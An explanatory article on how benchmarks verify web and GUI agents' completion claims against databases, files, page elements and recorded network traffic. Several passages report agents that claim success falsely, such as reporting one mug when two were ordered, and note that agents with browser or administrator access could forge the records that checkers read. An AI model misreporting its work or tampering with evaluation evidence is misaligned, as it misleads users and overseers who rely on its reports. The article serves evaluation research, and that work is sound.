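# Checking the claims of web and GUI agents against application and page state

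## What does an agent claim when it says a task is done, and what could show it?

A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It looks at the screen, clicks or types, and repeats this until it decides to stop. A web agent does this in a browser. Such agents are already products. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, lists Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw among the systems that browse the web, manage files and run desktop applications for a user.

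Much of the research uses copies of real software that the researchers host themselves, so they can reset it and inspect its state. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, with a shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects, a store-management system and 812 tasks. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for phones, with 116 tasks in 20 Android apps.

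An agent's completion report is the closing message or action that ends its run and says or implies that the task is done. It may be an ordinary sentence. In AndroidWorld, the agent can use a "status" action to declare the task complete or infeasible. ServiceNow's *Agent Response Schema*, written for a revised version of WebArena, requires a small structured record that gives the kind of action the agent performed and either a success code or a named failure such as "not found" or "permission denied". A bare "finished" is harder to interpret because, as Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, an agent can end its run with a completion action without claiming success.

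Any such report raises two easily confused questions, whether the agent did the task and whether its report is true.

### One order, from the click to the record

Suppose a user asks a web agent to buy one blue mug from an online shop and have it sent home. The agent ends with the report "I ordered one blue mug for $18 to your home address." In a typical shop, roughly this happens between the last click and the thank-you page:

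1. The agent clicks "Place order".
2. The page reacts to the click, and the browser sends a request to the shop's server with the item, the quantity, the address and the payment details.
3. The server checks stock and payment. If both are fine, it writes a new record into its table of orders.
4. The server sends back a response with a status code. A 200 means that the request succeeded, a 503 that the server is temporarily unavailable.
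5. The browser updates the page or loads a new one, often at a new address that contains the order number.
6. The browser draws the result, and "Thank you for your order" appears on the screen.

Evidence of the order can lie in several layers. The outermost is the pixels on the screen, which are all that a person normally sees. The DOM, behind them, is the browser's structured representation of the page, which scripts can read and change. The accessibility tree is a text outline of the interface's elements, made for screen readers, and many agents work from it instead of from a screenshot. The page's address can also be evidence. The network requests and responses lie below the page, and a tester can record them. The deepest layer is the backend state, the data that the application keeps on its server or disk, which for the mug is the record in the table of orders.

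Only step 3 creates an order. Steps 4 to 6 carry the news of it, and the news can go wrong. Yin and colleagues built a benchmark, BreakingWeb, out of exactly this. They took seven self-hosted websites and interfered with them at one of four points: the content already on the site, the structure of the server's state, the network traffic, or the page in the browser. A change in the browser can swallow the agent's click, so that no request ever leaves. A change in the network can forge a 200 response, and then the page thanks the customer for an order that the server never received. Yin and colleagues score the final backend state, so a run that ends on such a page fails whatever the agent reports. (Of the runs that their six main agents declared finished under interference, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the agent, though these are sites that the researchers altered to cause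 trouble.)

Even an accurate page can leave out part of the program's state. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) treats a screenshot as a function *f*(*s*) of the program's state *s*. The function is not one-to-one. Different states can produce the same screenshot, so the state cannot in general be inferred from it. In the paper's example, a spreadsheet cell displays a total, and the cell looks the same whether it holds a formula or a typed number. Clicking on the cell would reveal which it holds, but that takes a further step and produces a different screenshot. Similarly, if the shop's order page does not show whether the payment for the mug went through, an agent cannot find out by reading the screenshot more carefully.

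### Taking the report apart

"I ordered one blue mug for $18 to your home address" is one sentence, but it contains several statements, and a checker has to test each of them:

- There is an order in the user's account, and this run created it.
- The item is a mug, and the colour is blue.
- The quantity is one.
- The price is $18.
- The delivery address is the one that the user calls home.

The price is ambiguous, since $18 could be the price of the mug or the total with shipping, and whoever writes the check has to pick one. A common mistake is to check that an order exists without checking the quantity. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that was asked to record one video but recorded three clips and reported completion. Two simpler checkers passed the run, and only an inspection of the phone's media store revealed the extra clips. Similarly, a check that looks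 only for an order would pass an agent that bought three mugs instead of one.

The statements in the report also differ from the requirements of the task. Yin and colleagues divide the requirements into obligations, which are changes in state that the task requires, and invariants, which are parts of the state that the agent must leave unchanged. One of their tasks is to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four fails an obligation, while one that marks all five and an unrelated message meets the obligations but violates an invariant. For the mug order, the invariants cover the rest of the account (no second order, no changed address book, no new subscription), and the agent reported none of them.

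So everything on one list can be true while something on the other is false. If the user had asked for a green mug, every statement in the report could be true and the task would still have failed. If the user had named no price and the mug actually cost $20, the agent would have completed the task but reported the wrong price.

*DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work across several devices, sorts wrong declarations of completion into five groups, most of which have a counterpart in the mug order. The agent may leave out a required part of the task, confuse which device or location to act on, produce a result with wrong values, satisfy the final conditions on only some devices, or declare completion without confirming that the result persisted.

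### Four kinds of claim

The layer a checker should look at depends on what the agent claims. Zhou and colleagues divide their web tasks into finding information, navigating to a page, and changing content or settings. The three action types in the ServiceNow format (retrieve, navigate and mutate) match these categories almost exactly. Desktop work adds a fourth kind of claim, about how something looks.

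| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that best settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A page was opened | "The mug's product page is open" | The address, plus the page's content if the address does not identify the page |
| Information was found | "The blue mug costs $18" | The agent's answer, compared with the stored value or a known correct answer |
| Data was changed | "I ordered one blue mug" | The backend state, before and after the run |
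| Something looks a certain way | "The photo of the mug is centred" | The rendered screen or file |

For navigation tasks, WebArena's check can be as simple as comparing the final URL with the expected one. For tasks that ask for information, it compares the agent's answer with a reference by requiring an exact match, looking for required phrases, or asking a language model whether, for example, "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" mean the same thing. For tasks that change data, it retrieves the data and inspects it. If the task was to post a question in a forum, the check finds the latest post and looks at where it was posted and what it contains.

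The backend loses its advantage in the last row of the table. Yang and colleagues distinguish tasks whose result a program can read directly, tasks whose result is mostly readable this way but has one visual part, and tasks that are purely about appearance, such as the layout of a page. For purely visual tasks, the rendered screen is the right thing to check. *OSWorld 2.0* lets a model judge requirements that program checks handle badly, such as whether an edited image meets visual requirements or an email suits its context. These judgements make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the points for any task.

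### The outcome and the report are separate

An agent can do the task or not, and it can report success or failure. That gives four combinations.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | The order exists and the user knows it | The order exists, but the user thinks it failed and may order again |
| Task not done | No order exists, and the user waits for a mug | No order exists, and the user knows it |

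*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) names the outcomes in the bottom row. A false success is a failed run in which the agent claims to have completed the task, such as when an airline agent announces a refund that does not appear in the database. An honest failure is a failed run in which the agent admits it could not do the task or hands it over to a human.

The odd-sounding case in the top right cell has an ordinary cause: the server stores the order, but its response gets lost on the way back. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injects this fault, among others, into the work of agents that operate a GitLab site through tool calls. An agent that sees only the error has good reason to report that nothing happened.

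The table doesn't cover runs that end without a report. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with agents in simulated houses rather than GUIs. An agent may switch on the lamp as asked, then keep moving until it runs out of steps. The paper therefore gives two scores, one for whether the world ended up in the right state and one that also requires a matching final report. Two of the models reached the right state similarly often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a matching report was also required, the first scored 37.1% and the second 17.4%.

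Most evaluators measure only the rows of the table. These state-based evaluators are programs that decide success by reading the application's state, and for a task that changes data they ignore the agent's closing message. This prevents the agent's wording from affecting the result, and state is easier to compare by program than free text. When Advani sorted closing messages by typical phrases ("successfully" on one side, "I cannot" on the other), about a fifth of the failed runs matched both lists or neither.

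The drawback is that a pass-or-fail score is zero for both false success and honest failure. An honest failure wastes some of the user's time, whereas a false success stays hidden until somebody notices that no mug has arrived. Gupta adds that when the agent lacks permission, it may be right to stop and report this, even though the task fails.

A few benchmarks do check the agent's report. WebArena includes impossible tasks, such as finding a contact number that the shop does not publish, where the correct answer is to say that the task can't be done. When the instructions told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it identified 77.78% of the impossible tasks but also gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones. Without that instruction, it identified only 44.44% of the impossible tasks, but its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. GPT-4 is an old model, but this trade-off may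 still matter when rewarding agents for admitting failure. *WebArena Verified*, a later audit of all 812 tasks, introduced explicit status codes for such cases. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation* page for it, every task now has a check on the agent's final response, and tasks that navigate or change data typically also have checks on network traffic.

### Asserted and attested, persistent and volatile

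Sun and colleagues draw two further distinctions that help in judging evidence. The first is between asserted and attested evidence, which differ in origin. Asserted evidence is the agent's own account or stated intention, such as its completion report or a log line that reads "clicking Place order". A screenshot from just before the click is also only asserted evidence of an order, because it shows what the agent was about to do. Attested evidence is an observation of the state itself, such as a screenshot from after the click, a file, or the answer to a database query. In Sun and colleagues' scheme, a checker can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but asserted evidence alone can never establish that the agent met a requirement.

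The second distinction is how long the observed state lasts. Files, database records and saved settings are persistent. The current screen, the clipboard contents and the app in the foreground are volatile and may be gone a moment later. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a screen showing the edited text of a note is good evidence of what the editor displays, but finding out whether the agent saved the text requires checking the file.

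The shop's thank-you page is attested but volatile. It is a real observation, but it is direct evidence only of a page. The record in the orders table is both attested and persistent.

Persistent evidence can still be the wrong evidence. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The Downloads folder held a complete copy, but the calendar's own store contained only eight of them. Sometimes the user asks for a volatile state. One AndroidWorld task is to set a timer without starting it, and its check reads the time from the elements on the screen.

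These distinctions also matter when training agents. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks many times and strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score, called the reward. If the check behind the reward accepts "order placed" when the shop has no order, training strengthens both the false report and the failed run that led to it. Unlike a video game, a web shop has no built-in score, so developers have to construct one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) lists changes in the page address, changes in the DOM, the state of forms, and observable database changes as the usual inputs.

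## How is a claim checked against the application's database or files?

A program can check whether a shop has an order for a blue mug by reading the shop's table of orders before and after the agent's run and looking at what changed. Most of the work is making that comparison fair.

### From reset to verdict

A full state-based evaluator goes through six steps:

1. Reset the application to a known state, so that orders from earlier runs do not count.
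2. Save a copy of this state, called a snapshot.
3. Give the agent its instruction and let it act until it stops or runs out of steps.
4. Read the state again.
5. Compute the difference, which lists the records that appeared, changed or disappeared.
6. Test the difference against a list of required and forbidden changes.

BreakingWeb, the benchmark of deliberately disturbed websites, follows this sequence closely. Yin and colleagues build the starting state from a task name and a numeric seed, and the same pair always produces a byte-identical state. Their evaluator keeps a snapshot that nothing can alter during the run. Afterwards it lists every created, updated and deleted record, with the old and new values of each changed field. It does this regardless of how the run ended, so an agent that places the order and then runs out of steps still gets full credit.

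Some evaluators skip the snapshot and test only the final state. That works if the reset guarantees that the goal does not already hold. If the task is to turn on Wi-Fi and the phone starts with Wi-Fi on, an agent that does nothing will pass. AndroidWorld generates tasks by filling in names, dates and numbers at random. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that AndroidWorld's setup code reduces the risk of bad starting conditions, but no automated procedure confirms beforehand that every generated task is feasible and non-trivial.

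### The rule

Call the difference Δ, the set of obligations *P* and the set of invariants *N*. A run passes if and only if

- every obligation in *P* has a matching change in Δ, and
- no change in Δ breaks an invariant in *N*.

This rule uses neither the agent's closing message nor its clicks. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for computer-using agents, explains why the clicks are left out: if any sequence of actions that reaches the target state counts as success, evaluators can fairly compare agents that took different routes.

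In one BreakingWeb task, the agent must mark only the five unread invoice emails as read. The evaluator has a hidden list of these emails, but the agent has to find them through the interface.

| Messages the agent marks as read | Obligations met | Invariant broken? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five invoices | 5 of 5 | No | Pass |
| Four invoices | 4 of 5 | No | Fail |
| All five invoices and a newsletter | 5 of 5 | Yes | Fail |
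| Four invoices and a newsletter | 4 of 5 | Yes | Fail |
| None | 0 of 5 | No | Fail |

Yin and colleagues use maximum bipartite matching to pair each required change with a different actual change, and the obligation holds only if every required change can be paired. By contrast, a check that only counted five newly read messages would pass the agent that marked four invoices and a newsletter. Suppose the task is to buy one share each of two companies, and the agent buys one company's share twice. The number of new orders is correct, but only one of them can be paired with a required change, so the obligation fails. The sequence of the changes doesn't affect the result.

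Alongside the verdict, BreakingWeb calculates a graded score:

score = (Σ *w*ₚ*ρ*ₚ / Σ *w*ₚ) − Σ *λ*ₙ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here *ρ*ₚ is the fraction of obligation *p* that the agent met, *w*ₚ is the weight of that obligation, and *λ*ₙ is the penalty for each broken invariant *n*. If the agent marks four of the five invoices and breaks no invariant, *ρ* and the score are both 0.8. If it marks all five but incurs a penalty of, say, 0.3 for the newsletter, the score is 0.7. Only a score of 1 with no penalty counts as a pass. Invariants can only lower the score, because otherwise an agent could earn credit for doing nothing.

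### The mug order, before and after

Suppose the user asked for one blue mug, sent home, and the agent ends with the report from the previous section: "I ordered one blue mug for $18 to your home address." This time the agent had set the quantity to two. The user's orders before the run:

| Order | Item | Colour | Quantity | Total | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Teapot | White | 1 | $30 | Home |

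And after it:

| Order | Item | Colour | Quantity | Total | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Teapot | White | 1 | $30 | Home |
| 1042 | Mug | Blue | 2 | $36 | Home |

The evaluator also compares some other data:

| Other data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saved addresses | Home, Office | Home, Office |
| Subscriptions | None | None |
| Blue mugs in stock | 40 | 38 |

The difference contains one new order and one changed stock count. The shop lowers the stock count automatically with each sale, so an invariant should leave it out. The same applies to times and automatically calculated prices. One of BreakingWeb's shopping tasks is to put the cheapest electronics item in the cart. The check for this task requires the right product and a quantity of one, but accepts any value for the time and unit price, which the site fills in.

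For the mug, the obligation is a new order with item = mug, colour = blue, quantity = 1 and address = home. Order 1042 has the wrong quantity, so nothing in the difference matches the obligation, and the run fails even though the agent broke no invariant.

The same tables settle the statements in the report:

| Statement in the report | What the data show | True? |
|---|---|---|
| This run created an order | Order 1042 is new | Yes |
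| The item is a blue mug | Mug, blue | Yes |
| The quantity is one | Two | No |
| The price is $18 | $18 each, $36 in total | Only as the price per mug |
| It goes to the home address | Home | Yes |

Most of the report is true, but it says one mug was ordered when the order contains two. An ordinary state-based evaluator would record only "fail". If the user had asked for two mugs, the evaluator would pass the same data, even though the report of one mug would still be false.

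Now suppose the agent had placed two separate orders for one mug each. One of them satisfies the obligation, so whether the run fails depends on how the designer worded the invariant. "No other new orders" catches the duplicate, but "no new orders for other products" does not. BreakingWeb's cart task uses the looser kind, which protects only cart entries for other products. That may do little harm in a cart, since many shops merge identical cart entries (though not orders) into one with a quantity of two, which the quantity check would then catch.

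### Four working designs

The mug example assumes that the evaluator can read the shop's tables. In practice, someone has to arrange this access, and the arrangements vary a lot. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) sets agents office tasks on ServiceNow's cloud platform, such as ordering a laptop from a company catalogue. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) uses purpose-built replicas of 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Gmail and Airbnb. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses complete desktop computers running as virtual machines, and *AndroidWorld* uses an emulated phone.

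| Benchmark | What the check reads | Route | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Database records, and the open page for some tasks | ServiceNow's own programming interfaces | Rights to query the records, but no access to the platform's source code |
| REAL | The site's data in the browser | The test program captures the browser's storage | Control of the browser, which the agent may also have |
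| AndroidWorld | App databases, files and settings, and sometimes the screen | Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers | Complete access to the emulated phone |
| OSWorld | Files, settings, cookies, the accessibility tree and cloud data | Scripts that fetch data from the virtual machine and from cloud services | Control of the machine, plus accounts for the cloud services |

For a catalogue order, WorkArena's check queries the database for the request the agent created and compares its items, amounts and specifications with those in the task. It checks forms the same way, comparing up to 26 fields. Drouin and colleagues also write a scripted solution for every task, which shows that the task is possible and helps them notice when a platform update breaks it.

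ServiceNow hosts the platform, so resetting it is harder than resetting your own machine. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), a sequel with 682 longer tasks, creates a new user account for each task and deletes it afterwards. If one agent rearranges the columns of a list, the next agent doesn't see the change.

REAL's sites keep their data in localStorage, a store inside the browser. A test program compares this store before and after the run with a set of expected values, and every value must match exactly. Exact matching is practical because Garg and colleagues fixed the sites' dates, prices and messages in advance. On a real shop's site, localStorage would be much weaker evidence because the order is stored on the shop's server.

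REAL also has a security problem, because it lets agents control the browser through its developer interface, including by running their own scripts in the page. Those scripts can write to localStorage, so an agent could in principle produce the expected record without using the site's buttons. BreakingWeb separates the agent's access from the checker's more strictly. The agent can use only the routes that the website itself uses, while the routes for resetting the site and reading the difference require a secret that the agent never receives.

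AndroidWorld uses a short evaluator to check for a text message. It empties the phone's message database, lets the agent work, looks in the database for a message with the right number and text, and then empties it again. Many Android apps store their data in the same database format, SQLite, so Rawles and colleagues can reuse the code that looks for new or deleted rows. They chose apps that need no login and store their data on the phone. This method could not check an app that kept its messages on a company's server.

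OSWorld uses some functions to fetch evidence and others to test it. To check whether the agent deleted Amazon's cookies, one function retrieves the browser's cookies and another checks whether any are Amazon's. For a spreadsheet task, the evidence is the file. According to *OSWorld*'s project page, the benchmark has 134 evaluation functions for 369 tasks. Some tasks require the agent to have the administrator password, which it could use to alter much of the evidence on the machine.

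*OS-MAP* reports that state-based evaluation needs substantial reverse engineering, because someone has to find out where each program keeps the relevant data and how to extract it.

### When to read the state

If a shop takes ten seconds to write an order to its database and the evaluator reads the database after two, the evaluator will reject a successful run. Waiting longer solves this but leaves more time for changes that the agent did not make. A check that runs right after the agent's report can also pass an order that the shop cancels an hour later because the bank declined the payment.

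Rawles and colleagues warn that the effects of an action on a phone may take a while to appear. Their software can wait until the elements on the screen stop changing before it captures them. This helps with what the agent sees, but the app may still be writing to its database in the background. A safer check reads the stored data repeatedly until the expected record appears or a time limit runs out. A check for forbidden changes has to continue until the time limit, since an unwanted second order could arrive late.

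The event that triggers the reading also matters. In REAL, an agent signals that it has finished by opening a special address, and the test program then captures the browser's data. In WorkArena, placing an order ends the task. Boisvert and colleagues describe an agent that ordered an iPad case instead of iPad Minis and immediately failed the run. A person might have cancelled the order and bought the right item.

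OSWorld runs a post-processing step after the agent's last action and before retrieving files. Such a step needs care because it can change the files being checked. If a script saved every open document before fetching it, an agent that forgot to save would still get credit for saving.

Some correct answers also change over time. For a question such as how many citations a paper has, *OSWorld* fetches the current number during evaluation and compares it with the agent's result. This is better than using a stored answer that goes out of date, but if the paper gains a citation between the agent's reading and the evaluator's, a correct answer will look wrong. AndroidWorld avoids such problems by setting the phone's clock to the same moment in October 2023 at the start of every task, so "tomorrow" always means the same day.

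### What the comparison misses

The rule is only as accurate as the designer's list of obligations and invariants. Suppose the user's home address appears twice in the account, once with "Street" and once with "St.", and the agent picks the entry that the designer did not expect. The mug will arrive, but a check for one particular address record will fail the run. The rule can also pass a run that should fail, for example if the agent adds gift wrapping for $5 and the obligation does not cover wrapping.

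More flexible conditions help with the first kind of error. BreakingWeb's checks can accept a range of numbers, any of several values, a fragment of text or an approximately matching name. However, each relaxation can also let wrong values through. For example, a condition loose enough to accept both "J. Doe" and "Jane Doe" may also accept "John Doe".

A check misses side effects outside the data it compares. BreakingWeb's cart task requires the products, addresses, payment methods, orders, returns and other cart items to stay unchanged, but its list of invariants leaves out the site's wishlist and reviews. An agent that put the right item in the cart and also added something to the wishlist would apparently pass. AndroidWorld's text-message check, as published, looks only for the required message, so an agent that also sent a message to someone else would still pass. Comparing every table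 would catch more side effects, but the designer would then have to exempt everything the application changes by itself, such as stock counts, timestamps and notifications.

On a shared system, other people's changes also appear in the difference. If a second customer buys a mug during the run, the orders table gains a row that has nothing to do with the agent. The evaluator can restrict the comparison to the agent's account, which is easier when each task has its own account, as in WorkArena++. BreakingWeb gives each run a separate copy of the site's data. Neither remedy helps with services outside the researchers' control. Eight of OSWorld's tasks use Google Drive, and they can fail during setup because of a changed network address or Google's access limits. The maintainers allow researchers to leave out these eight tasks.

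Some requirements leave no record in the database or files. When a WorkArena task asks the agent to sort or filter a list, the check inspects the page in the browser instead of the database. *OS-Helix* (2026), which describes agents that combine clicking with running code, addresses the general problem of converting a desktop's final state into a form that a program can check. Document structure, metadata and saved settings can usually be converted this way, but page layout, the contents of a drawing canvas and temporary interface states may not be. For the latter, its evaluators use a vision-language model, alone or together with program checks.

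Requirements about the agent's conduct are even harder to check against the database. If the user wrote "ask me before you pay", the orders table looks the same whether or not the agent asked.

### Why a correct state does not confirm the agent's story

Completion reports often describe how the agent did the task, for example "I compared three blue mugs, chose the cheapest and checked the address before paying." The database might show a correct order for the cheapest blue mug. That order supports the claim that the agent bought the mug, but the agent could have picked the first mug in the list, which happened to be the cheapest, and never looked at the address.

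In one of Boisvert and colleagues' failed runs, an agent had to register a new computer. It typed the serial number into the right field but could not find the cost centre field, which was on another tab, so it typed the cost centre over the serial number. It then stated in its reasoning that it had successfully filled in the serial number. This mistake would be visible in the final record. If the agent had fixed the field before submitting, however, the record would be correct even if the agent falsely reported that it had entered everything correctly the first time.

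The evaluators are designed to ignore how the agent did the task. In *OS-Helix*, an agent that clicks through a spreadsheet and one that changes the file with a script receive the same verdict if the files end up the same. That is reasonable for measuring whether the task was done, but a pass is no evidence for a claim about how it was done, such as "I entered the figures by hand and checked each one."

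The two snapshots show that the order appeared during the run, but this doesn't quite prove the agent's claim "I placed the order." Someone else with access to the account could have placed it. To rule this out, the evaluator needs to isolate the account from other users or keep a record of who sent the request.

Checks along the way provide some of the missing evidence. In one WorkArena++ task, the agent creates an account for a new employee, orders a laptop and assigns it to that person, and the evaluator validates these steps one by one. BreakingWeb's server keeps a log for debugging, which isn't used in scoring. A request log could show whether the mug order took one attempt or three. A checker would need the trajectory to test whether the agent compared prices first, and even that shows only which pages the agent opened and what it wrote about them.

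## What do the address, the page's elements and the network traffic prove?

Many checks never touch the database. Sometimes nobody has arranged access to it, and sometimes a benchmark's designers prefer evidence that is easier to record. What remains is the browser's address, the elements of the page, and the traffic between the browser and the server. To judge this evidence, it helps to split the mug order into stages:

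| Stage | State of the order | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | The quantity box contains a 1 | The DOM or the accessibility tree |
| Submitted | The browser has sent the order to the shop's server | The network traffic |
| Stored | The server has written the order into its table | The database, or a page that the server builds from it |

An order can fail before it is stored. The agent may fill in the form without submitting it, or the server may reject the browser's request.

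### WebArena's checks

Much of current practice comes from WebArena (Zhou et al.), which checks the result of the agent's actions. Many earlier benchmarks compared the actions themselves with a reference sequence.

When a task asks a question, both loose and strict matching can misjudge the answer. In one task the agent must find the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The check accepts any answer that contains both, so an agent that pasted in the whole customer list would pass. Another task asks which customer has cancelled the most orders, and the answer must be exactly "Samantha Jones". That rule would reject a pasted list, but it would also reject "The customer is Samantha Jones".

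The address check can also be too strict. One task is to open the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user. GitLab puts the filter in the address, so the check requires the address of the list filtered to show the user as assignee. An agent that opened the unfiltered list and found the right entries by reading would fail.

If the task changes data, the check uses a locator to fetch the relevant content, then looks for required text in it. The locator can be a database query, a call to the site's programming interface, or a selector (a short expression that picks out a page element). Zhou and colleagues chose whichever was feasible for each task.

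One of these tasks is to post a question on the forum asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The check works like this:

1. It finds the address of the latest post.
2. It opens that address.
3. It uses a selector to extract the text of the post.
4. It tests whether the address contains "/f/nyc", the New York forum, and whether the text contains "a car in NYC".

Although this check reads a page element, it is fairly good evidence of what the forum stored, because step 2 requests the post from the server, and an unsubmitted draft would not be there. If the selector had read the form the agent was writing in, the same words would have proved only that the agent typed them.

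Step 4 is weaker. The text "/f/nyc" would also match the address of a forum called "nycfood", and a post that says "I sold a car in NYC" contains the required phrase but isn't a question. The check also covers only the latest post, so an agent that posted in the wrong forum and then again in the right one would pass even if the first post was still there.

### How the address and the page can mislead

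An address shows where the browser is. A confirmation address with an order number in it is decent evidence that an order was placed, since the number normally comes from the server. But WebArena's agents can go straight to any address, so an agent could open the confirmation page of last month's order. The page at the right address may also be a login form or an error message. On sites that update the page without changing the address, the address gives no evidence of the update.

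Page elements can be wrong in more ways. A home address field may contain text that nobody has submitted. A message such as "Order placed" may appear before the server replies, because some developers show the expected result immediately to make a site feel faster and withdraw it if the server refuses. A checker that reads the page before a refusal arrives would accept an order that never existed. Selectors also break easily. If the shop renames the element that holds the order number, a checker looking for the old name finds nothing and rejects a successful run.

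*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses checks that distinguish a draft from a finished change. It has 2,910 short tasks on 97 types of interface component, such as date pickers, sliders and tables with filters. Each check tests the "committed end state". Changes to some components take effect at once, but others need a click on Apply, Save, OK or Confirm.

In one task, the page contains three similar small tables: Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and then click its Apply button. These are some of the ways the run could end:

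| What the agent leaves behind | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Late" and "EUR" selected for Invoices, Apply not clicked | Fail |
| "Late" and "EUR" applied to Payouts | Fail |
| "Late" and "EUR" applied to Invoices, and a filter on Orders as well | Fail |
| "Late" and "EUR" applied to Invoices only | Pass |

In the first row, both menus show the values in the instruction. A check of the menus alone would pass this row, and an agent that looked only at them might well report success.

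Agents often make this mistake. Guan and colleagues used a program to sort five models' 8,864 failed runs by cause. It attributed 11.6% to a missing commit or confirmation, and another 19.9% to the agent losing an open menu, an editing mode or a selection before it could commit. When a language model sorted the 2,752 failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the shares were 20.0% and 15.0%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but in both, about a third of the failures happened between the draft and the commit.

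The check is a script that reads the component's live state inside the page. Guan and colleagues keep the target values out of the DOM, the accessibility tree and the page text, so the agent can't look them up. For a filter, only the state in the page matters. For a mug order, the same kind of check would prove that the page had registered the click on "Place order", but not that the order had reached the server.

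### WebArena Verified: comparing the report with the traffic

WebArena Verified, which came out of ServiceNow's audit, replaces page selectors with recorded traffic. While the agent works, the browser's automation software logs each request and response in a HAR (HTTP Archive) file, a standard format for web traffic. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the file holds the address, method, headers, status code, response body and timing of each exchange. The evaluator uses the method to tell navigation from changes, because GET normally asks for a page or data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally change something.

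Redesigning a page can break a check that relies on selectors, but it often leaves the underlying requests unchanged, so a check on network traffic keeps working. Researchers can also correct a faulty traffic check and rescore old runs from the recorded traffic. With a database check, they could do that only if they had saved the database after every run.

The other half of the method is the structured final answer, which has fields for the operation, its status, retrieved data and error details. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the agent must count successful orders for each month from January to May 2023, and it writes "Jan" for one month and "March" for another. The evaluator converts both to a standard form before comparing the counts, so it doesn't need a language model to decide whether "Jan" means January.

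Take the earlier run in which the agent ordered two blue mugs instead of one and reported success. The shop and its values are invented here, but the comparison uses the kinds of fields listed in ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator*:

| Source | Field | Recorded | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's answer | Operation | Mutate | Mutate |
| Agent's answer | Status | SUCCESS | SUCCESS |
| Agent's answer | Retrieved data | None | None |
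| Request | Method | POST | POST |
| Request | Address | /checkout/order | /checkout/order |
| Request | Item sent | Blue mug | Blue mug |
| Request | Quantity sent | 2 | 1 |
| Request | Delivery address sent | Home | Home |
| Response | Status code | 200 | 200 |

The answer passes its check, but the request fails because of the quantity, and the run scores 0. In a sample failure from ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, the agent's answer also passes, but no recorded request matches the page that the agent should have opened.

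The separate results are more informative than the score. If the answer check passes but the traffic check fails, the agent has probably claimed a success that did not happen. If the traffic check passes but the answer check fails, the agent may have done the task and misreported it. Both runs score 0, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

The format also omits most of what the agent would tell a user. For tasks that change data, ServiceNow requires the field for retrieved data to be empty, so "I ordered one blue mug for $18 to your home address" becomes "mutate, SUCCESS". The check can expose a false claim of success, but it cannot test whether the agent told the user the right quantity or price. That would require extra fields for the order details.

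Having the agent state the operation does help when it misunderstands the task. In ServiceNow's example, the task is to retrieve some data, but the agent only opens the page that contains it. The original check looked only at the page and passed the run. The new one fails it because the agent reports a navigation instead of a retrieval. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* describes a less clear-cut case, in which the task is to open a page and the agent runs out of steps while it happens to be on the right one. ServiceNow considers a pass incorrect here because the agent never reported success, though a user who only wanted the page open might disagree.

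### What the traffic check leaves out

The evaluator first searches for requests that match the expected address and headers. By default it then tests the last of these, and with another setting it accepts any of them. Neither setting counts the requests, so the check would pass even if the agent placed the correct mug order twice. The documented fields describe only requests that must occur, so an unwanted newsletter subscription would go unnoticed unless another check tested for it.

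Some checks also include the referer, a header that names the page the browser came from. In ServiceNow's example, the agent must reach a checkout page from the shopping cart. This rules out an agent that typed in the address, but in other tasks it may penalize a harmless shortcut. In another example, the check requires the agent to reach a product page from the search results, so an agent that found the same product through a category menu would fail.

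In the released *WebArena Verified* tool, the evidence for a change to data is a request and its response. The evaluator works offline from the saved files and doesn't query the shop's database. ServiceNow's list of things that traffic checks can't establish includes how the page looks, whether certain text appears on it, and the state of scripts in the browser, but not the stored record. The documentation even describes network traces as covering "backend checks", and the paper's abstract mentions verifying backend state for tasks that change data.

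### When the right answer is that the task failed

In the original WebArena, the correct answer to an impossible task was "N/A". An agent could get credit for giving up after a glance at the first page. WebArena Verified requires a specific status instead:

| Status | When the agent should use it |
|---|---|
| NOT_FOUND_ERROR | The item, user or page does not exist |
| ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR | The platform does not support the action |
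| PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR | The user lacks the necessary rights |
| DATA_VALIDATION_ERROR | The input is missing or has the wrong format |
| UNKNOWN_ERROR | Something else went wrong, such as an unreachable site |

The status the agent reports must match the expected one exactly. If an agent cannot delete a project because the user isn't an administrator, it should report a mutation with a permission error. Reporting "not found" instead would score 0.

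ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* argues that this discourages guessing, since with *M* possible codes a blind guess is right about one time in *M*, or 20% of the time with five codes. An informed guess would do better, though, because the task often suggests the code. For example, if an agent gives up on finding a product, "not found" is the obvious choice.

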